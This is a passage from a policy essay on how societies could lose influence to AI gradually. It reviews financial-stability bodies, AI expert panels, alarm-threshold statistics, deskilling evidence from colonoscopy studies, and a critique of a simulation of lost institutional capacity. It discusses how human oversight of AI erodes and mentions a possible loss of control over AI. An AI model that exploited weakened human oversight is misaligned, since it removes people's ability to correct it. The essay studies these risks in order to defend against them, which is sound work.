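Recommendations did better. Across the 24 the ESRB had assessed, recipients complied fully in 61% of cases and largely in 16%. In another 20% they took no action but gave a sufficient explanation. The ESRB judged only one jurisdiction non-compliant. These percentages are rough because some grades cover a whole recommendation and others only part of one.

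France received its warning in 2019. Its national authority later capped most borrowers' repayments at 35% of income and mortgage terms at 25 years. Joyez and colleagues attribute these limits partly to the warning and say the limits prevented excessive risk-taking. But they work for the Banque de France, whose governor normally has a vote on the ESRB. The 2024 review also came from insiders, and it didn't compare the warned countries with similar ones that had received no warning. Some of the 18 might have tightened their rules anyway.

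The reviewers argue that the figures may also understate the ESRB's influence, because authorities may act before an expected recommendation arrives, and a government facing opposition at home may welcome outside pressure. Both effects are plausible but leave little evidence. The ESRB's influence on the public is easier to judge. Outside readers opened its 2022 annual report 294 times in a year, though this counts only readers who accepted the website's cookies.

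### The American alternative

The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, which would be impossible in the ESRB. The council also has stronger legal powers than the ESRB. It can place a large financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision, and a research office in the Treasury can subpoena data on its behalf.

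Those powers have proved hard to keep in use. The council placed four companies under Federal Reserve supervision, but by the end of 2018 the Federal Reserve no longer supervised any of them on that basis. One had won in court, and the council had released the others, some of which had changed their business enough to justify release. But a power that targets named companies gives each of them a reason to fight it, and it is poorly suited to a loss of human influence to which thousands of organisations each contribute a little.

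### What the ESRB's scientific committee concluded about AI

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report published by the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee in December 2025, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues matched eleven existing features of AI with five sources of systemic risk, such as common exposures and a lack of substitutes. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems was the only feature that made all five worse. They also expected excessive trust to become a problem, because a system that does well in good times will encourage people to use it for untested tasks.

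Cecchetti and colleagues added two features that AI might develop in future. One is a loss of human control over a self-aware AI, and the other is people becoming so reliant on AI that they can no longer do the tasks themselves. They note that complete reliance could have lasting consequences for society even if the AI behaves ethically. In finance, decisions such as how much risk to take would depend on the preferences of the companies that supply the AI.

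Researchers who started from bank runs and debt thus reached a concern close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could lose influence while every system works as intended. But they call both features uncertain and leave the most disruptive economic scenarios out of their assessment. Most of their proposals concern financial stability, such as higher capital requirements, labels on products that use AI, and automatic trading halts, and none would measure whether bank staff could still assess a loan.

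The ESRB would also have limited power to act on the concern. Cecchetti and colleagues say the EU's macroprudential authorities can't regulate AI developers, because the developers aren't financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. The report also isn't an official ESRB position. In a shorter version, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues state that the views are their own.

They also warn that supervisors who rely on commercial AI tools could come to depend on the industry's own reports and assurances, as happened with complex derivatives before 2008. Reviewers face a version of this problem in their own work. The paper discloses that Google's NotebookLM produced the first draft of its executive summary, which was then edited extensively. That is a reasonable use of the tool, but a body looking for agenda control would want to check what such a draft had left out.

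### Four bodies that could look across society

Finance has a body that covers its whole system, but no institution has that task for human influence. The closest existing arrangements are three groups of experts who assess AI and a government analysis of slow-moving risks.

| | Does its remit cover loss of human influence? | Can it demand data? | Must anyone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Partly, through work and personal autonomy | No | No |
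| UN scientific panel | Broad enough to, outside military uses | No | No, but governments discuss its findings |
| EU scientific panel | Only if the risk comes from a general-purpose AI model | Yes, through the Commission | No, but the Commission may investigate |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | Broad enough to, but not its focus | No | No |
| ESRB, for comparison | Only where it threatens financial stability | Yes, sometimes after justifying the request | Yes, if it makes a recommendation |

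**The International AI Safety Report** reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its second edition, from February 2026, covers effects on jobs and risks to human autonomy, including the weakening of people's skills and judgement. Of the four bodies, it comes closest to the subject, but it relies on research that others have published and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Its influence comes through its readers, such as Cecchetti and colleagues, who took their working definition of AI from the 2025 edition.

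A review of published research can usefully show that there is little evidence, but it can't supply what is missing. For example, if no agency has published its override rates, the review can't include them.

**The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has a similar role and a wider membership. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The resolution requires the summary to be relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

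The panel regularly presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up, but governments can ignore them without giving a reason. The panel could still help a good deal by proposing common measures of human influence for national statisticians to adopt, since countries will find it hard to compare results if each invents its own.

**The EU AI Act's scientific panel** is the only one of the four that can formally raise an alarm. It can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents from the model's developer or evaluate the model itself, but the alert doesn't oblige it to do either. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs for its own work.

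The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole", so a loss of human influence isn't obviously outside it. But the definition ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the panel's alert must concern a particular model. If 10,000 organisations used 50 different models to take over decisions from people, the panel might have no model to name. It would have a stronger case if most of the organisations used the same model.

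**The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis**, published in July 2025, covers pressures that build up over years, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, as well as AI. It is the only one of the four designed to cover many kinds of slow risk. Officials can use it to consider how one risk affects another, which they would need to do to detect feedback between the economy and the state.

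However, it is a document, not a standing body. It gives nobody new rights to information, and no department has to explain what it did in response. It also treats AI as one risk among many, so a loss of influence that spread through health care, lending and welfare could be split across several entries or missing from all of them.

No two of these arrangements combined could do what the ESRB does. The two research reviews come closest to covering the subject, but they can't demand data. The EU panel can obtain data through the Commission, but only about models, and the most important figures are held by the organisations that use those models. None of the four can require a reply.

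### Choosing when to sound the alarm

A review body with good data would still have to decide how much bad news justifies a warning. The ESRB's reviewers want its published indicators to feed into a risk assessment that triggers warnings, with methods clear enough for outsiders to predict the result. This would make unwelcome figures harder to ignore, and it would also make it important to choose the right rule for issuing warnings.

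Take a body that follows 20 indicators of human influence, such as override rates in hospitals and the share of people who can reach an official with the power to change a decision. In years when nothing is wrong, each indicator has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one sounds is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A body that issued a warning whenever any indicator was triggered would raise a false alarm in nearly two years out of three, and people would soon stop listening. If it waited until four indicators were triggered in the same year, the annual chance of a false alarm would fall to about 1.6%, or roughly once in 60 years.

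The drawback is slower detection of a real decline. Suppose such a decline begins, and each indicator's chance of triggering an alarm rises to 10% in the first year, 15% in the second and 20% in the third. The table compares four rules, assuming that errors are also independent from one year to the next.

| Indicators that must sound together | False alarm in an ordinary year | Alarm in the first year of a decline | Alarm by the end of the third year |
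|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 13% | 77% |

The first rule almost always detects the decline immediately, but it raises an alarm nearly as often when nothing is wrong, so its alarm is weak evidence of a decline. An alarm from the strictest rule is much stronger evidence, but it probably won't come until the third year, and in nearly a quarter of cases it won't have come by the end of that year.

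These figures change if the indicators are correlated. Suppose the 20 indicators come from five data sources, four from each, and indicators from the same source always sound together. The chance of at least one false alarm falls from 64% to 23%, because there are only five independent chances of error. But the chance of at least four false alarms rises from 1.6% to the same 23%, because a single faulty source sets off four indicators. Requiring four alarms instead of one therefore no longer reduces the risk of a false alarm.

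The body could fix the rule by requiring alarms from two different sources, which would reduce false alarms to about 2.3%. But it would then have only a 43% chance of catching the decline within three years, compared with 77% for four alarms out of 20 independent indicators. A new source would help, but more indicators from the same five would not, so a public survey may be more useful to a review body than a dozen extra questions on a form that managers already fill in.

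A single threshold may be the wrong design. The ESRB needs more votes for a recommendation than for a warning, and a review body for AI could similarly require more evidence for a stronger response. Two indicators might prompt questions to the organisations concerned, and four might prompt a formal recommendation. The body would then send unnecessary questions in about one year out of four, a modest burden for catching 61% of declines in their first year.

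The ESRB's reviewers hope that authorities will act early when they see an indicator approaching its threshold. But if the rule is public, authorities might also find a way to improve the indicator without improving the underlying situation. The body could reduce this risk by publishing the rule and most of the indicators, but choosing at random each year which offices to inspect.

### The case against a central body

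People who favour local experiment have reason to distrust a new central institution, because it would be remote from the work it judged. Its staff might spend months investigating a fall in override rates that a ward nurse could explain in minutes.

The industry could also come to influence such a body. The ESRB's reviewers recommend consulting more people in the market but caution that these people may play down a risk to avoid new rules. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that public authorities already compete with banks, hedge funds and technology companies for scarce AI experts. A body that recruited from AI developers, and whose staff hoped to return to them, might be slow to conclude that people were relying on AI too much. Besley and Hennessy recalled that the Financial Services Authority won praise for its light touch before 2008.

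Central bodies can also be slow. The ESRB issued its first housing warnings in 2016 and its first housing recommendations in 2019, so three years passed before anyone had a duty to respond.

Defenders of a central body can reply that it can audit and question without writing rules, and leave the remedy to people who know the work. The ESRB's housing warnings worked roughly like this. Some countries required banks to hold more capital and others limited what households could borrow, and the ESRB later assessed whether each response was enough. Because the responses differed, the ESRB could compare them, which is how regulators are supposed to learn under experimentalist governance.

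The same method could apply to the benefits agencies in the earlier example, whose reports on appeals didn't match what claimants said in a survey. A review body could talk to caseworkers and claimants, and ask the agencies to explain the mismatch within three months. It wouldn't need to tell them how to run an appeal. These conversations would also make the review body less remote, because it would hear from the nurse as well as reading the override rate.

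The reply is less convincing on capture and delay. Rules like the ESRB's ban on members with positions in the financial industry would help against capture, though members could still hope for such a position later. Deadlines would help against delay. The ESRB already sets them for its recommendations, and a body for AI could set one for every question it asked.

For some losses, the body would also have no responsible authority to question. The ESRB can write to a banking supervisor about mortgages, but no regulator is responsible for people who ask a chatbot how to vote or whom to trust. The body could ask the chatbot's developer how people use its product, but the developer can't answer for what a whole society has stopped deciding for itself. The body would have to address its recommendation about such a loss to a parliament or a government.

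## Whether people could still notice and reverse the loss

The checks discussed so far mostly depend on people who can recognise a poor decision. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment may subvert the ordinary ways societies correct their course, and may cause harms that people can't easily recognise in advance. If they are right, people could become less able to detect the loss of influence as it proceeds.

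A benefits office could go through this in five steps:

1. AI decides most claims, so staff get less practice.
2. Their expertise declines, and new staff never acquire it.
3. They stop recognising the AI's poor decisions.
4. The office's reports stay favourable, because it can report only the errors that staff recognise.
5. Returning the work to people becomes more expensive, because the office would have to train them from scratch and few people remain who could teach them.

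### A late alarm and a fading one

A warning system may never detect a growing problem if it becomes less sensitive as the problem grows, whereas a system that is only slow will detect it eventually. Suppose that the share of poor decisions at the benefits office starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point a year. Staff recognise every poor decision at first, but the share they recognise falls by a tenth each year. The office investigates if its reports show that more than 4% of decisions are poor. The reported share never reaches 4%, so the office never investigates.

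| Year | Poor decisions | Share that staff recognise | Poor decisions in the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 59% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 15% | 21% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |

If staff had kept their skills, the reports would have passed 4% in year five. Even with a five-year delay in reporting, the office would have investigated in year ten. Because their skills fade, the reported figure never rises above 3.5%, and the office appears to be improving after year ten.

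Whether a decline would be detected depends on how fast skills fade. If the share that staff recognise fell by only 3% a year, the reports would still pass 4% in year five. Evidence that people lose some skill therefore doesn't by itself show that a decline would escape detection.

Kulveit and colleagues' claim covers more than professional skill. They point out that societies took decades to learn about the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and that AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. People who noticed a loss might also be unable to act on it, because a state with AI-powered surveillance could predict and shut down protests. They present these as possibilities, without estimating their likelihood.

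### Doctors who got used to AI

Some of the most direct evidence on the early steps comes from medicine. AI can reduce how much practice staff get while improving results, which gives them a good reason to accept it. In a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women.

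Evidence that skill then declines comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot these growths.

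The share of these unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, and the link with AI remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Every doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers said in The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates.

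A single doctor could hardly have noticed the decline. If a doctor did 100 unaided examinations before the change and 100 after it, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two rates by about 6 points, as much as the whole decline. The researchers could see it because they pooled records from four centres, and because doctors there still did some examinations without AI.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. It compared two periods at the same centres, without a control group of centres that didn't use AI, so another change between those periods could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so a heavier workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous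 exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

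| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The Norwegian trial can't rule out a sizeable decline among experienced doctors either, since its confidence interval is roughly compatible with a fall from 28% to 23% or a small rise.

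The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. They mention an earlier finding that doctors move their eyes less when AI helps them look for polyps, a habit they might drop once they stop using AI.

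If the loss were temporary, returning work to people would be easier than the five steps imply. Detection would still suffer, because staff would be least alert while using the AI, which is also when they would be responsible for noticing what it missed.

There is some evidence that people overlook AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Routine use in hospitals also did not expose the poor performance of a system for predicting sepsis. In a later outside test, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

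Less is known about people who learn their work with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as clinicians losing skills they already had, which leaves out trainees who never learn those skills. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

### A model in which capacity never recovers

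Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, uses a simulation to try to estimate when an institution would pass a point of no return, which the colonoscopy studies don't address. The setting is a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, structural risks. Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention will make this worse, and that institutions will move their experts from prevention to emergencies and delegate more decisions until nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI.

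The model has three main quantities:

- Capacity is an institution's ability to contest and change AI recommendations.
- Delegation is the share of decisions about resources that AI makes without human deliberation.
- Salience is how strongly AI amplifies events that grab attention.

Higher salience increases delegation, and so does lower capacity. Capacity then changes from year to year:

Capacity next year = capacity × (1 − 0.08 × delegation − 0.09 if capacity goes unused)

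An institution that delegates everything and leaves its capacity unused therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. Sahoo reports that at these rates the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years at slower rates of 3% and 2%, and 8 to 12 years if both rates are 15%. Measures such as public registers for contesting AI decisions delay the point of irreversibility to 25 to 35 years, and protected funding for prevention work delays it to about 38 years.

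Sahoo's equation multiplies capacity each year by a number no greater than 1, so capacity can never rise. It leaves out the training of new analysts and the relearning of skills. Sahoo treats the result as robust because the loss becomes irreversible at every set of rates, but the equation guarantees a decline. If institutions rebuilt a tenth of their lost capacity each year, capacity would settle at 37% in the 17% case instead of falling towards zero. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, a result the published equation can't produce.

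The paper gives no value for the threshold below which recovery becomes infeasible, so the rates alone don't determine when the loss becomes irreversible. At a loss of 17% a year, capacity drops below a half in the fourth year, a quarter in the eighth and a tenth in the thirteenth.

The sources for the rates are also doubtful. Sahoo cites a 2009 article for the claim that complex cognitive skills fade by 10–20% a month, but the article's title is "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Another citation, supposedly to research on organisational succession, leads to a paper titled "Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity". Even the lower cited rate, 10% a month, would mean losing 72% of these skills in a year, far more than the 9% in the model.

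Sahoo's historical test uses a fall in US federal spending on prevention, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. These figures measure spending rather than expertise, and the paper does not link the fall to AI. The paper also describes the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending. That would make the federal budget about $174 billion, but it is actually trillions of dollars.

The simulation provides almost no evidence about when, or whether, a loss would become irreversible. It does show that, to find out, researchers would have to measure how fast capacity fades, how fast people can rebuild it, and how much can be lost before they no longer have the means to rebuild it.

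### The case that people would interrupt the process

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that people would lose influence so quietly. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include many feedbacks that worsen the loss but none that restrain it. In Jedlička's view, they leave out organised resistance, open conflict and differences between countries, and so treat people as onlookers while technology determines what happens.

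On this view, people don't need accurate measurements to resist. Customers who believe a bank is failing will withdraw their money and bring it down, even if it was sound. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may likewise organise against it, whether or not AI was responsible. A translator who has lost her job doesn't have to judge the quality of machine translation to know that something has changed. This view is a serious challenge to the five steps, which assume that detection requires expertise.

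Several groups could interrupt the process, and each would notice different things:

- People harmed by a visible failure might refuse to use the system again. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research showing that people sometimes reject automation after seeing it make mistakes.
- Rivals could offer an alternative. A bank that kept its loan officers could advertise them, and a country that delegated less could show others what they had given up. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ.
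- Courts could force an agency to explain decisions that its own staff had stopped examining. A single determined claimant might be enough to start a case.
- Workers and voters could demand limits. Jedlička points to creative workers who have used strikes and collective bargaining to contest AI, and notes that the people now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

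Suppose each of the four groups has a 5% chance of halting the process in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds within 20 years is 98%. Even if every group's chance shrank by a tenth each year, the figure would be 83%. So the sceptics could accept that the decline weakens all four groups and still expect at least one to succeed.

Their case is weaker if the checks fail together. If all four groups relied on the same AI systems for information and advice, they might act as a single check, and the chance would drop to 36%. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this joint failure because they think a loss of influence in one sector spreads to the others. They also argue that competition wears down resistance in countries as well as firms. A country that kept people in charge might fall behind its rivals economically or militarily and have to follow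 them.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only in passing and assume that AI-powered security forces would contain it. That objection is fair, but the charge that they ignore restraining forces is overstated, because they discuss whether states, markets and culture might keep one another in check and say that people can still intervene.

Jedlička's historical examples also support both sides. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. These workers had noticed what was happening to them, but Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a brief direct impact. He adds that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that a gradual loss might continue for a long time before unrest broke out.

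His critique is persuasive against the idea that people would lose influence smoothly and without resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance would come in time or address the right problem. People who act on what they can see may win limits on layoffs while AI continues to choose which options reach their elected representatives.

### Observations that could settle the disagreement

It would be more informative to see what happens after something goes wrong or somebody objects than to see whether people protest. Neither a wave of protests nor a quiet decade would settle whether the sceptics are right, because Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the protests would fail, and Jedlička allows for long calm periods.

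| What to observe | If people can still correct course | If the decline weakens correction |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system fails badly | Organisations return some decisions to people | They replace it with another AI system |
| Staff stop using AI | Their unaided skill recovers | It stays low, and few people can teach them |
| Independent reviewers find poor decisions | Staff had already challenged most of them | Staff had challenged few, and fewer each year |
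| A union or court wins limits on AI | The limits last | Employers or governments abandon them to keep up with rivals |
| Countries adopt AI at different speeds | The differences persist | The countries converge on heavy delegation |

The third test is the most direct because it compares what staff noticed with what they could have noticed. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations, but that number is as ambiguous as an override rate. Sahoo also warns that a register of objections can make further delegation look legitimate even when hardly any objections succeed. Reviewers should therefore count how many justified objections changed a decision.

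The Norwegian trial slightly supports the sceptics on the second test. However, it covers one narrow skill in doctors who had already learned it, and it can't show whether an institution could recover after delegating for a generation.

### Keeping people who can judge the AI

Independent reviewers can find poor decisions only if their own skills have not faded. Joint withdrawal tests would show whether organisations can manage without AI for a few weeks, but somebody must also be able to judge whether the work is good. Organisations could preserve this ability by keeping two kinds of comparison group: people who normally use AI but do a random sample of their work without it, and people who always work without AI.

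Having both would help answer Osmani's objection to the Polish study. Suppose everybody gets busier, and unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% among doctors who normally use AI but from 28% to 25% among those who never do. AI would then account for about 3 of the 6 points lost in the first group. Hospitals would have to assign doctors to the groups at random, because those who volunteered to work without AI might be unusually skilled.

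To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in one group, researchers would also need about 800 examinations before the change and 800 after it, so small clinics would have to pool their results.

This could leave patients worse off. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. At those rates, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in 144 fewer of every 1,000 examinations. The additional adenomas found with AI were mostly small, and the trial didn't measure cancers or deaths, but a patient could still reasonably refuse to take part.

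Periodic tests can avoid some of this harm. Doctors could mark growths on recorded examinations, including some in which the AI had made mistakes. In a benefits office, staff could decide a sample of claims themselves and have the AI check their decisions before telling the claimant. Staff would get regular practice, and the office would learn how often they caught errors that the AI missed.

The examiners who mark the tests may have lost some of their own judgement too. This is less of a problem in colonoscopy, where a laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma, than in decisions with no such check, such as whether a family should have received emergency housing. For those decisions, an agency could keep an archive of old cases with the reasons that experienced staff gave before AI arrived, and note where the law has since changed.

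Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno question whether an AI-free human baseline still exists to preserve, because AI may already have shaped people's behaviour before anyone records it. A caseworker who never opens an AI system may still follow guidance that AI drafted, or learn the job from colleagues who rely on it. Organisations could reduce this influence by giving the comparison group its own training materials, but they can't remove it entirely. That is a reason to form the group soon, since one formed in ten years would probably be further from the baseline than one formed today.

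Comparison groups would also be easy to cut, because they would look slow and expensive next to colleagues who used AI. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for long-term prevention work, which legislators could change only with a supermajority, and a rule that people must deliberate on some high-impact decisions. These ideas have merit even if the simulation's dates are wrong. On a smaller scale, a regulator could require each hospital to do a minimum number of unaided examinations, so that no hospital could gain an advantage by dropping them.

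Comparison groups can protect skills that people use in identifiable jobs, but no country can keep a second electorate that lives without AI. For influence over politics and culture, the nearest substitute is to compare countries or regions that have delegated different amounts to AI. This would remain possible if Jedlička is right that countries will follow different paths, but it would be much less useful if competition pushed every country towards the same heavy reliance on AI.
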